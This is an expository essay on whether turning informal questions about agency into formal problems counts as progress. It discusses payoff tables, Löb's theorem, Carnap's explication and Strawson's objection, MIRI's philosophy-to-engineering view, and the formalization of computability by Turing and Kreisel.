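# Whether turning open questions about agency into precise formal problems counts as progress

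## What it means to turn a question about agency into a formal problem

An agent is anything that chooses between acts based on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a firm or perhaps a computer program. Philosophers have long asked questions about agents in ordinary language. When should one agent cooperate with another? Can a reasoner trust the conclusions it will reach later, or those of a machine it builds? What would have happened if an agent had chosen otherwise? Since the mid-twentieth century, game theorists, logicians and computer scientists have replaced several of these questions with exact mathematical problems, some of which now have fully proven solutions. Decision theorists, logicians and philosophers of method disagree about whether these solutions answer the original questions.

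Here, an *informal question* is a question as someone first asked it, before anyone defined its terms exactly. A *formal version* is a mathematical problem that someone offers as an exact statement of all or part of that question. Getting from one to the other takes a surprising number of decisions, as the question "should I cooperate with someone who reasons as I do?" illustrates.

### From a question to a table

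A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) supplies a setting. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep the cap they have or give it to the other, and both would rather have two caps than one. Say that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Giving is "cooperating" and keeping is "defecting". The payoffs, Bill's first, are then:

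| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Bill does better by defecting whatever Rose does, so game theorists say that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating. The same holds for Rose. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. A two-player game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested accomplices who must each decide whether to confess.

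The dominance argument is valid, and it requires only that each player know their own payoffs. But it makes no use of the words "who reasons as I do", and the table doesn't represent how the players think. Anyone who asked the question because of those words may reasonably feel that the answer doesn't address what they asked.

Whoever draws up the table settles several things that the informal question left open, including what the players know. If we change one number so that Rose values keeping both caps at 2 instead of 4 (because she would feel bad about it), she no longer has a dominant move, since she now does best by giving if Bill gives. She still ends up keeping her cap, but only if she knows Bill's payoffs, knows that he is rational, and works out that he will keep his.

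The formal problem also depends on what the players can do. If either can walk away, and both get 2 whenever one does, Bill's best reply to Rose defecting is to leave. Defecting is then no longer dominant, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Repeating the game also changes the problem. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, whose idea of equilibrium Flood and Dresher wanted to test, commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. The objection that a result applies to a neighbouring question therefore dates from about the time the game was invented.

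Formalizing the question also requires deciding what counts as an answer. It could be a dominant move or a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing their own move alone. The two standards agree in the table above, but they can disagree in games with three moves. In some variants, mutual defection is the only equilibrium even though defecting does not dominate any other move. Flood and Dresher seem to have thought that the dilemma was evidence against treating equilibria as the natural "solutions" of games. The "should" in the informal question does not specify which standard to use.

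The hardest choice is who the players are. "Someone who reasons as I do" could mean someone who runs the same procedure line for line, someone whose different procedure gives the same output in every situation, or someone who happens to reach the same conclusion this time. A *program game*, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before choosing a move, can make the phrase exact. "Reasons as I do" then becomes a relation between two pieces of source code. This version does represent how the players think, but it replaces Bill and Rose with software.

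### Proof, and what a theory can prove about itself

A program that reads another program and tries to work out what it will do is reasoning about a computation. To make this precise, researchers usually replace "work out" with "prove". Proof is attractive because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a single, unproblematic meaning, and philosophers cannot say the same of knowledge or necessity.

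A *formal theory*, as the term is used here, consists of axioms written in an exact language and everything that follows from them by logic. There must be a mechanical test for whether any given sentence is an axiom. *Peano arithmetic* is the standard example. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction. A sentence is *provable* in the theory if there is a finite deduction of it from the axioms, which is different from the sentence being true.

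Since sentences and deductions are strings of symbols, a logician can code them as numbers. The statement "some number codes a deduction of P" is then a statement about numbers that Peano arithmetic can express. Logicians abbreviate it as $\Box P$, "P is provable". The consistency of Peano arithmetic becomes the arithmetical sentence $\neg\Box\bot$, where $\bot$ is a falsehood such as "0 is not equal to 0".

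By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind that is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence expressing its own consistency. Such a proof would give no reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one expressing its consistency.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. In words: if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", the theory already proves P. In symbols, with $T \vdash P$ for "T proves P":

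$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the falsehood $\bot$. "If $\bot$ is provable, then $\bot$" means the same as "$\bot$ is not provable", so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove $\bot$.

The proof is short. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derive it from three facts about provability:

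- If T proves A, then T proves $\Box A$.
- T proves that if $\Box(A \to B)$ and $\Box A$, then $\Box B$.
- T proves that if $\Box A$, then $\Box\Box A$.

Suppose T proves $\Box P \to P$. A standard construction gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Reasoning inside T: if S is provable, then by the second fact, if $\Box S$ is provable too, P is provable. By the third fact $\Box S$ is indeed provable, so P is provable. By the supposition, P. This establishes "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. So T has proved S, and by the first fact it also proves that S is provable. Hence T proves P. (Put "true" for "provable" throughout and the same reasoning seems to show that Santa Claus exists, which is Curry's paradox.)

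Löb's theorem shows that a theory, even a sound one, can prove "if P is provable in this theory, then P holds" only when it also proves P. LessWrong's *Löb's theorem*, a page on a forum where many of the later arguments took place, explains this in terms of trust, saying that Peano arithmetic cannot vouch for itself about P unless it also proves P. That is a natural gloss, but "trust" is an informal word, and the theorem itself contains a box for provability and an arrow for implication. Somebody has to argue separately that these symbols can represent an agent's trust in its own reasoning.

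The three facts above are the usual test for a "provability predicate", but an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that the predicate "is a sentence" also passes it. Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem both hold trivially for that predicate. Löb's theorem is therefore about proof only because we interpret the box as provability, and the derivation uses nothing from that interpretation beyond the three facts.

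### Explication

Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher of science who did most to describe this kind of replacement, called it *explication*. In his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he defined it as transforming an inexact concept, the *explicandum*, into an exact one, the *explicatum*, which takes over its theoretical work. The explicator first clarifies informally which use of the old concept is at issue, and only then proposes the new one. Carnap set four requirements for the result:

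- Similarity: in most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one.
- Exactness: the new concept has explicit rules of use that fit it into a well-connected system of concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps in stating many general truths, which means laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

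All four come in degrees. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he held that there can be no single "correct" explicatum, just as there can be no correct choice of language. Anyone asking which candidate serves better must also ask in a language other than the candidate's own. So no theorem proved inside a formal version of a question about agents can show that the version was a good one to choose.

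Similarity is the requirement that people dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, it is the only one of the four that refers to the old concept. Someone could show that a formal version is exact, fruitful and simple without considering the informal question. Peter Strawson's *change-of-subject objection* to Carnap, that a formal version answers a different question from the informal one, is a complaint about similarity.

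Carnap wanted a formal notion to be similar to the original, but he allowed considerable differences where they made it more useful. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. We would learn little new from a formal notion that matched the old one exactly, while each departure that makes it more useful also makes it less obviously a version of the same thing. They conclude that formalization is inherently paradoxical but still worth doing.

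It helps somewhat that explication serves a purpose. De Benedetto (2023) holds that this dependence on a task distinguishes it from most conceptual analysis, which seeks an account of a concept that holds regardless of purpose. On that view, we can't judge whether the table of payoffs is a good version of the question about cooperation until we know who was asking and why. Bill, holding a cap, and a programmer designing software to deal with copies of itself may need different versions.

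### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Carnap's account is cautious about what a replacement achieves. Luke Muehlhauser gave a bolder one in 2013, when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the theory of making advanced AI safe. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, he argued that philosophical questions become mathematical problems and then engineering ones. His main example was causality. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what, and some held that it was impossible, or possible only by experiment. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causal relations from data without experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

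Muehlhauser placed the problems of "Friendly AI", AI that stays beneficial as it rewrites itself, at various points along the same path. One example was superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike. Muehlhauser wrote that it "seems" to have become mathematics, "for the most part", through the work of Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops, and of Moshe Tennenholtz before them. If he was right, the opening question about cooperation had largely become a mathematical one.

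Muehlhauser wrote "seems" because he thought people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His cautionary example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. He held that it does not fully solve the problem of induction, for "relatively subtle reasons" that he did not go into, though some very sophisticated thinkers had announced that it did. He also described two papers on self-modifying agents as toy versions meant to produce insight, not as solutions to even a small piece of the problem.

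The essay includes most of the material for doubting its own claim. Muehlhauser could pick out causality as a success because it had already succeeded. In the Solomonoff story, capable people believed in a success and, by his account, were wrong. A reader can't use the picture of a path to tell, at the time, which kind of case they are looking at.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had a stricter test. He requires the terms of a philosophical analysis to be useful for writing a program, an approach he calls "executable philosophy" in the Arbital article of that name. Twenty pages explaining the "goodness" of a chess move in terms of which moves are "better" bring no one closer to a program that plays chess. Trying to write the code often reveals confusion in an idea that sounded sensible in English. To pass the test, "someone who reasons as I do" has to be made precise, for example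 as "a program with the same source code as mine".

Yudkowsky also recommends deliberately changing the question. Instead of asking whether free will is compatible with determinism, he would ask which algorithm in the human mind produces the feeling of free will. Some algorithm must produce it, so the new question certainly has an answer, while the old one may not. That is an advantage, but the new question is about psychology, and a person could accept a complete account of the algorithm and still ask whether they are free.

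He saw the danger, at least in general terms. He warned against mistaking one computable ingredient of a good move, such as control of the centre of the board, for the whole of what makes it good. He also asked people who think they have a solution to check whether they have "merely chopped off all the interesting parts of the problem". This check is not itself executable, because it depends on somebody remembering what was interesting and being honest about whether it is still there. A reader commenting on the page raised the opposite difficulty, asking how one would put a question like "are there unverifiable truths?" into terms of AI design at all.

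### What people mean by progress

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "progress". When people say that formalizing a question is progress, they may mean that someone has answered the informal question, shown that it is ambiguous, found a hidden assumption in it, proved theorems, or developed a working method. A single piece of work can do only one of these.

The most ambitious claim for a formalization is that it answers the original question, and this is the only claim to which the change-of-subject objection directly applies. Defending it requires showing that the formal version kept whatever made people ask the question. The dominance argument, for example, answers a question about a payoff table. It answers the question about someone who reasons as I do only if that similarity in reasoning makes no difference, which needs a separate argument.

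Showing that a question was ambiguous requires less, and Carnap's own work is a good example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished two things scientists might mean when they say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H. They might mean that E makes H likely, so that $P(H \mid E)$ is above some threshold, or that E raises the probability of H, so that $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. The two can differ. Before a die is thrown, "not a six" has probability 5/6. Learning that the number is even lowers the probability to 2/3, so the hypothesis is still likely although the evidence counted against it. Carl Hempel had found that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap explained this by saying that the principles were true of different notions. He admitted that he had confused the two in parts of his book's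 first edition, which is decent evidence that the distinction was not obvious.

Stating a problem formally often exposes hidden assumptions before anyone has proved anything difficult. Bill and Rose's payoff table alone shows that the case for defecting depends on there being no third option. Once Rose's payoffs change, the case also depends on what she knows about Bill. These findings clarify the argument for defecting, but they don't settle whether to give away the cap.

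People rarely dispute whether a theorem is true. Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952 by showing that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. Henkin's question was already precise, so there was no translation into formal terms to dispute. Disputes begin when someone applies the theorem to agents and trust. Counting theorems does not help judge progress either, although Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness may seem to encourage it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, trivial changes can produce endless variants of any general statement.

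Muehlhauser's path is supposed to end in usable methods, the easiest kind of progress to check. According to the MIRI essay, Pearl's mathematics led to software that runs on ordinary computers, but engineers had managed to approximate Solomonoff induction only for very limited uses. The causality example is also special because "How can we learn what causes what?" is already a request for a method, so a working method answers it. An answer to "Should I cooperate with someone who reasons as I do?" must include what to do and, probably, why. A program that cooperates with its copies would be a usable method, but Bill could still want to know whether the reasons for building it are reasons for him to cooperate.

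## Two older cases: temperature and computability

Scientists replaced "warmer" with temperature centuries ago, logicians replaced "effective method" with an exact definition in 1936, and both replacements have lasted. Carnap used temperature to illustrate explication, and people who think a formal version can capture an informal notion usually cite computability. Neither case is about agents choosing between acts, but philosophers have argued over both for decades, so it is fairly clear which objections to a formal version hold up and what evidence can answer them.

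### Temperature as an explication

Carnap (1950) distinguishes three kinds of concept in *O explikaci*, a Czech edition of the chapter that sets out his method. "Warm" is classificatory because it sorts things into kinds, "warmer" is comparative because it ranks them without numbers, and temperature is quantitative because it assigns each thing a number. A ranking already has some logical structure. Nothing is warmer than itself, and if the soup is warmer than the plate and the plate is warmer than the table, then the soup is warmer than the table. But a ranking alone gives no meaning to the claim that the difference in warmth between the soup and the plate is greater than the difference between the plate and the table.

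Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, takes the replacement of "warmer" by temperature through Carnap's four requirements, assuming that "warmer" depends only on our sensations. The two concepts are similar because what feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. Temperature is exact because thermometers supply explicit rules for using it, and those rules are simple. It is fruitful because it appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, which is also simple:

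$$pV = nRT$$

Here $p$ is pressure, $V$ is volume, $n$ is the amount of gas, $R$ is a constant and $T$ is temperature measured from absolute zero. If someone seals air in a rigid can and heats it from 300 to 360 kelvin, the pressure rises by a fifth. No comparable law describes how warm the can feels.

How warm something feels does not always match its temperature. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in iced water, then put both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, although a thermometer in the bowl gives a single reading.

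Carnap's discussion of a similar case suggests that the thermometer does not correct the hands. Before zoology, "fish" meant roughly "animal that lives in water", and whales counted. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one covering cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. Carnap denied that they had refuted an old belief that whales are fish, since the old word applied to whales correctly. In his view, they had changed a rule of language, though for factual reasons. Animals with gills and cold blood have much more in common than animals that live in water, so a larger number of general statements are true of them. Zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that still included whales and seals, but they chose the narrower one because it was more fruitful in this way.

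### Strawson's objection

Strawson replied to Carnap in a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, point out that Strawson accepted replacing a concept for the purposes of science. He objected to the idea that the replacement could solve a philosophical problem about the original concept.

The objection starts from the fact that people use everyday concepts to plead in court, judge each other's characters, and describe how things look and feel. A concept designed for stating scientific laws serves fewer of these purposes, so it can't simply replace an everyday one. Philosophical puzzles come from the everyday concepts. Strawson said that offering a scientific definition to someone with such a puzzle is like handing a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

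A typical puzzle is an argument in which every step looks right but the conclusion looks wrong. He also thought that solving one requires finding the faulty step or showing that the conclusion is acceptable, and then explaining why the step had seemed right or the conclusion wrong. Pinder thinks that most of Strawson's critics have overlooked the need for this explanation.

Strawson asked whether the fact that an object can feel warm to one person and cold to another implies that it is really neither. Pinder turns the question into an argument about a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The premises are that nothing can be both warm and cold, and that there is no reason to say that just one of Jessica and Luke is wrong. The conclusion is that the plate is neither warm nor cold, and has no other property of that kind.

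If we rewrite the argument in terms of temperature, it is obviously bad. The plate has whatever temperature the thermometer shows, so if Jessica and Luke disagree about that, at least one of them is mistaken. But this doesn't tell us what was wrong with the original argument. It doesn't follow that one of them must also be mistaken about whether the plate is warm, and even if it did, we still wouldn't know why it seemed that neither had to be. Pinder suggests that people use "warm" both to track a quality of objects and to report how those objects feel, but use "temperature" only to track a quality. If the puzzle depends on the double use of "warm", a concept with a single use can't reproduce or explain it.

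A referee for Pinder's article suggested that "warm" may stand for two concepts, one objective and one subjective, a solution that would meet Strawson's standard. On the objective reading, there is reason to say that either Jessica or Luke is wrong. On the subjective reading, "warm to Jessica" and "cold to Luke" don't conflict. The argument fails on both readings, and it looked sound because people confuse the two. This solution uses no thermometer, so Strawson seems to be right about his own example, although someone who already knows about thermometers may find the distinction easier to draw.

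Besides objecting that explication changes the subject, Strawson had a different complaint about new concepts that stay very close to the old ones. Anyone who uses such a concept to solve a puzzle has to explain exactly how it resembles and differs from the everyday concept. This requires an accurate description of the everyday concept, and that description may solve the puzzle on its own. Strawson accepted that the constructed concept could help, but he thought the description contributed most to the solution.

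### Carnap's reply and Maher's

Carnap compared natural language to a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but ideal for few. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife.

Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, sides with Carnap but thinks this reply fails. The bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, so nobody criticizes him. Strawson's puzzled philosopher wants to know how to use the pocketknife properly, and a microtome doesn't help with that. Pinder agrees, but he thinks the analogy fits cases where nobody is asking about the old concept. For example, after finding many objects similar to Pluto, including the more massive Eris, astronomers needed a principled classification, and in 2006 they defined "planet" exactly. They were not trying to explain the everyday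 idea of a planet, so they can hardly have changed the subject.

Carnap also argued that people who run into paradoxes don't fully understand how to use their own words, and he cited Zeno's paradoxes of motion. Schroeder and Preston answer that using a word and correctly explaining its meaning are different skills. A child who says the ball has moved is using "moved" well, even if she has no answer to Zeno.

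Maher offers a better defence. Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary sentence S is true. We replace its concepts with exact ones to get a new sentence S′, then settle whether S′ is true. Maher concedes that this doesn't settle S, but it can help. Trying to write S′ may reveal that S was ambiguous or incomplete. If the new concepts have matched the old ones in other cases, that is some reason to expect a match here. We can also translate the proof about S′ back into ordinary words and see whether it convinces us.

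Maher's example is the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G "confirms" (makes more probable) the law that all F are G. Trying to write this claim formally makes it clear that Nicod didn't say what else we are supposed to know. Maher assumes we have no background evidence. Hempel had argued that the resulting claim is true, and I. J. Good had argued that it is false. Maher proved that its formal counterpart is false and then explained the reason informally. In standard logic, "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns. We are almost certain there are none, so we are almost certain that the law is true. If we found a white unicorn, a non-white one would no longer seem so incredible, and we would be less sure that all unicorns are white.

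Schroeder and Preston object that our near-certainty that there are no unicorns is itself background evidence, which Maher had excluded. They make the same complaint about his calculation for a world of two objects, where each has a 0.001 probability of being a raven and a 0.1 probability of being black. They argue that those numbers could only come from experience. A defender could answer that the proof only needs some admissible assignment of probabilities on which Nicod's claim fails. But Maher offered the unicorn story to make the result convincing in ordinary words, and the complaint about the story seems fair.

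They also argue that his treatment changes the meaning of confirmation. Maher wanted his result to resolve Hempel's paradox of the ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so by Nicod's principle a white shoe should confirm it. Maher accepts that such an observation can raise the probability that all ravens are black. Schroeder and Preston reply that raising a probability is not what scientists mean by confirmation. The probability that ten throws of a fair die will all be sixes starts at about one in 60 million, and after nine sixes it has risen to one in six. In Maher's sense the nine sixes have confirmed the prediction, yet the tenth throw is no more likely to be a six than before. When scientists say that evidence confirms a law, they mean that it also makes untested cases more likely to fit the law.

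This criticism works better against what Maher says about ravens than against what he says about Nicod. Nicod's claim was about probability, and Maher kept that meaning. But the raven paradox concerns scientific evidence, so a solution in terms of probability has to show that probability is the relevant notion.

Schroeder and Preston have a more general argument against Maher. If the exact concept differs considerably from the ordinary one, the proof about S′ may depend on the difference and so establish nothing about S. If the difference is too small to affect the argument, we could have argued about S directly, and S′ was unnecessary. The claim about small differences seems too quick, because people may need the formal version to find an argument, even if the argument can later stand without it. Schroeder and Preston would leave such preliminary thoughts in the author's notebooks, but these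 thoughts matter if we want to know whether formalizing a question helps to answer it. The worry about large differences is more serious. To meet it, the explicator needs an independent reason to think that the two concepts agree in the respects the proof relies on.

### Fruitfulness or similarity first

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach argued that the right balance between Carnap's requirements depends on the explicator's aim. According to Pinder, he distinguished explicators who serve the sciences, and so put fruitfulness ahead of similarity, from those who want to understand the old concept, and so put similarity first. He called the first approach Carnapian and the second Oppenheimian, after Paul Oppenheim. Strawson's two complaints match this distinction. He objected that fruitfulness-first explications change the subject, and that similarity-first ones add little to an accurate description.

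Schupbach thought that experiments could establish similarity. He proposed the following measure of how well a hypothesis $h$ explains evidence $e$:

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h)=\frac{\Pr(h\mid e)-\Pr(h\mid \neg e)}{\Pr(h\mid e)+\Pr(h\mid \neg e)}$$

If $h$ has probability 0.8 given the evidence and 0.2 without it, the measure is 0.6. Schupbach told participants how many black and white balls each of two urns contained, picked one urn without saying which, and drew balls from it. After each draw, they marked on a line how well "the balls are coming from urn A" and "the balls are coming from urn B" explained the results so far. On average, his measure came closer to their judgments than any rival measure he compared it with.

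This is real evidence of similarity, and few formal versions of philosophical concepts have anything like it. But Pinder doesn't think it answers Strawson. Strawson's claim was that most of the philosophical work lies in finding out whether two concepts are similar, not that we can't find out, so Schupbach's experiment could even support him. One could reply that checking for similarity is part of explication, in which case Strawson was praising one part of the method while undervaluing the whole. Pinder thinks the choice between these descriptions is mostly a matter of how we classify the work.

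His own test is whether the new concept still gives rise to the old puzzle, and he applies it to scepticism. A vivid dream could be indistinguishable from my present experience, so it seems that I don't know I am sitting in my armchair. If a philosopher replaces knowledge with "true belief produced by a reliable process", my belief about the armchair may meet that definition even though I can't rule out a dream. The puzzle then doesn't arise, and nobody has explained why it seemed to. If the philosopher instead uses a contextualist concept, the standards for counting as "knowing" shift with the conversation. Each step of the sceptic's argument then holds in some conversation, but the steps never all hold in the same one. This concept reproduces the puzzle and suggests that it arose because we didn't notice the standards shifting. Whether or not contextualism is correct, this is the sort of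 answer Strawson was asking for.

Pinder adds that the charge of changing the subject applies only when the theorist gives up the old concept. Maher's arguments require both concepts because he reasons from one to the other. A theorist who wants a good classification of mental states and has no interest in the everyday word "knowledge" is free to give it up. So Pinder would drop Schupbach's distinction and judge fruitfulness by the theorist's own aim, whether that is stating laws or understanding the old concept.

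The payoff table for Bill and Rose does badly on this test because it leaves out how the players reason. It can't represent one player's thought that the other will presumably decide the same way, so the puzzle disappears, much as the puzzle about warmth disappears when we switch to temperature. This is harmless as long as we remember the original question, but if we treat the table as a replacement for it, Strawson's objection applies in full.

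### The paradox of adequate formalization

The tension between similarity and fruitfulness resembles an older problem, the "paradox of analysis", which philosophers discussed in connection with G. E. Moore in the 1940s. It seems that a correct analysis must mean the same as the concept it analyses and so be uninformative, while an informative analysis must differ in meaning and so be incorrect. Dutilh Novaes and Reck observe that Carnap knew of this discussion. He avoided the paradox by requiring only similarity instead of sameness.

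Dutilh Novaes and Reck think this makes the problem milder without removing it. They call the remaining conflict, between staying faithful to the old concept and revealing something new, the paradox of adequate formalization. A referee suggested "trade-off" as a less dramatic name, but they kept "paradox" because an explicator can't give up all similarity to the old concept. Without any similarity, the new concept wouldn't be a version of the old one.

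One of Dutilh Novaes and Reck's own examples suggests how to ease the conflict between similarity and novelty. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted the future price of Bordeaux wines from summer temperature, rain at harvest and rain during the previous winter. His formula did better than predictions based on the prices of the young wines, which depend largely on experts who smell and taste them. The formula is nothing like the experts' procedure, and some of its advantage comes from that difference, because it works the same way every time. Similarity and novelty conflict when an explicator needs both in the same respect. Here the question stayed the same and only the way of answering it changed. Dutilh Novaes and Reck leave open which kind of similarity matters, and mention sameness of purpose as the possibility that philosophers have explored least.

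### Turing's human computer

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which asks for an effective method of determining whether any given sentence of first-order logic is logically valid. An effective method, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of instructions that a person can follow without ingenuity and that always produces an answer after finitely many steps.

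Someone could answer "yes" by presenting a method and letting others check it, without defining "effective method". But answering "no" means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires an exact account of what counts as a method. So, unlike Strawson's question about the plate, the informal question itself required a formal version, at least if the answer was negative.

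Alan Turing gave such an account in "On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem" (1936). "Computer" then meant a person who calculates, usually with pencil and paper, and Turing began by asking what such a person can do in a single step.

- The person writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. Calculation doesn't depend on the page having two dimensions, so one long strip of squares will do.
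- The person uses finitely many different symbols. With infinitely many, some would look so alike that nobody could tell them apart.
- What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and on their state of mind. They can take in only a limited number of squares at once. (To compare two very long rows of nines, they have to count, perhaps ticking the digits off as they go.)
- There are finitely many relevant states of mind, since otherwise some of these would also be too alike to distinguish.
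- Any larger operation breaks down into steps in which the person changes one symbol, shifts attention by a limited distance, or enters a new state of mind.

A simple machine can imitate each of these steps. A *Turing machine* has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, suppose the tape contains a row of strokes and the head starts on the leftmost stroke. The rules "if you read a stroke, move right" and "if you read a blank, write a stroke and stop" add one to the number the strokes represent.

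"State of mind" is a vague phrase for a mathematical definition, and Turing offered a way to do without it. The person doing the computation can always stop and resume later if they leave a note explaining how to continue. This note, which consists of symbols on paper, can then replace the state of mind.

With this definition, Turing could prove that the answer to the decision problem is "no". In its modern form, the argument first shows that no machine can determine, for every machine and input, whether that machine will eventually stop. Suppose some machine H could do this. We could then build a machine D that takes the description of any machine, uses H to find out whether that machine would stop when given its own description, and does the opposite. Given its own description, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H can't exist. If every effective method corresponds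 to a Turing machine, then an effective method for deciding logical validity would let us build H, so no such method exists either.

That proviso is the *Church–Turing thesis*, and applying the result to the original question depends on it. The proof relies on every machine having a finite description that another machine can read, which is exactly true of Turing machines but not obviously true of "methods". By Schroeder and Preston's argument, a proof that depends on the exactness of the new concept should tell us nothing about the old one. That doesn't follow if the two concepts cover the same cases, and Turing gave reasons to believe they do. Each restriction on the machine comes from a limit on a person following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* remarks that Carnap paid little explicit attention to clarifying the old concept first. In Turing's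 case, most of the support for the formal version comes from that clarification.

Turing idealized the person doing the calculation as someone who never gets tired or runs out of paper, so some calculations that count as possible would take longer than the solar system will last. This idealization makes his negative result stronger, because an actual person following instructions can't do anything the idealized person can't.

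### Independent definitions that agree

Before Turing, Alonzo Church at Princeton had proposed two definitions of effective computation. One used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, and the other used the recursive functions, which are built up from equations. Church also published a negative answer to the decision problem shortly before Turing's paper appeared. His student Stephen Kleene showed that the two definitions pick out the same functions, and in 1937 Turing showed that his machines compute exactly those functions too. Emil Post, working separately in New York, published almost the same model as Turing's machine, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes.

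This agreement is evidence that the definitions captured something that existed before any of them. If each had picked out an arbitrary part of the informal notion, the parts would be unlikely to match exactly. The set of computable functions also stays the same when a Turing machine has extra tapes, a two-dimensional page or a larger alphabet, though these may make it faster.

Agreement between definitions is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can all share the same mistake. Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal unsatisfactory at first, and by most accounts he accepted it only after reading Turing, even though Church's definitions already agreed with each other by then. Turing added an argument that started from the informal notion of computation and explained why a person following rules could compute nothing beyond what the definitions covered. Post objected to calling the thesis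 a definition. He regarded it as a working hypothesis about human beings that needed continual verification, and he worried that people would stop checking it if they thought of it as a convention.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Turing believed that any argument for his thesis must rest in the end on intuition. In "Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs" (1967), the logician Georg Kreisel showed that one can sometimes get by with very little of it. Suppose that I is an informal notion, and that we can find two exact notions, a narrow one N and a wide one W, for which three things hold:

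$$N \subseteq I, \qquad I \subseteq W, \qquad W \subseteq N.$$

In a squeezing argument, everything that is N is clearly I, everything that is I is clearly W, and a theorem shows that everything that is W is also N. All three therefore cover exactly the same cases, even though nobody has defined I.

Kreisel used it for logical validity. Informally, a sentence of first-order logic is valid if it is true however we interpret its non-logical words and whatever things we take it to be about. Mathematicians define validity as truth in every structure whose domain is a set. The two might differ because there is no set of all sets, so a sentence might be true in every set-sized structure but false when we take it to be about all the sets there are. To rule this out, Kreisel let N be provability in a standard proof system and W the mathematicians' definition. Every provable sentence is informally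 valid, since the axioms hold under any interpretation and the rules preserve truth. Every informally valid sentence is true in every set-sized structure, since those structures are among the interpretations. And by Gödel's completeness theorem, every sentence that is true in every set-sized structure is provable. So every sentence that is true in every set-sized structure is also informally valid.

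The philosopher Peter Smith later constructed a squeezing argument for computability. N is computability by a Turing machine, whose rules a person with enough time and paper could clearly follow. For W he used a more general kind of machine due to Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky. It stores its data in a network of cells that it can rewire, but it can inspect and change only a patch of limited size at each step. Any mechanical procedure a person can carry out on paper plausibly fits this description, whatever layout the person uses. If so, effective computability is the same as computability by a Turing machine, because Kolmogorov and Uspensky's machines compute nothing that a Turing machine can't.

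Nobody proves the two claims about the informal notion, so a sceptic can still reject one of them. But the sceptic then has to describe either a provable sentence that isn't valid or a mechanical procedure that no such machine could imitate. That dispute is much more manageable than one about whether a definition "feels right".

The argument also requires an informal notion that is already fairly sharp. Dutilh Novaes and Reck cite Smith's doubts about whether people have any single pre-theoretical notion of logical consequence. For example, someone who thinks premises must be relevant to a conclusion will deny that everything follows from a contradiction. Standard proof systems allow that inference, so for this person even the narrow notion includes too much.

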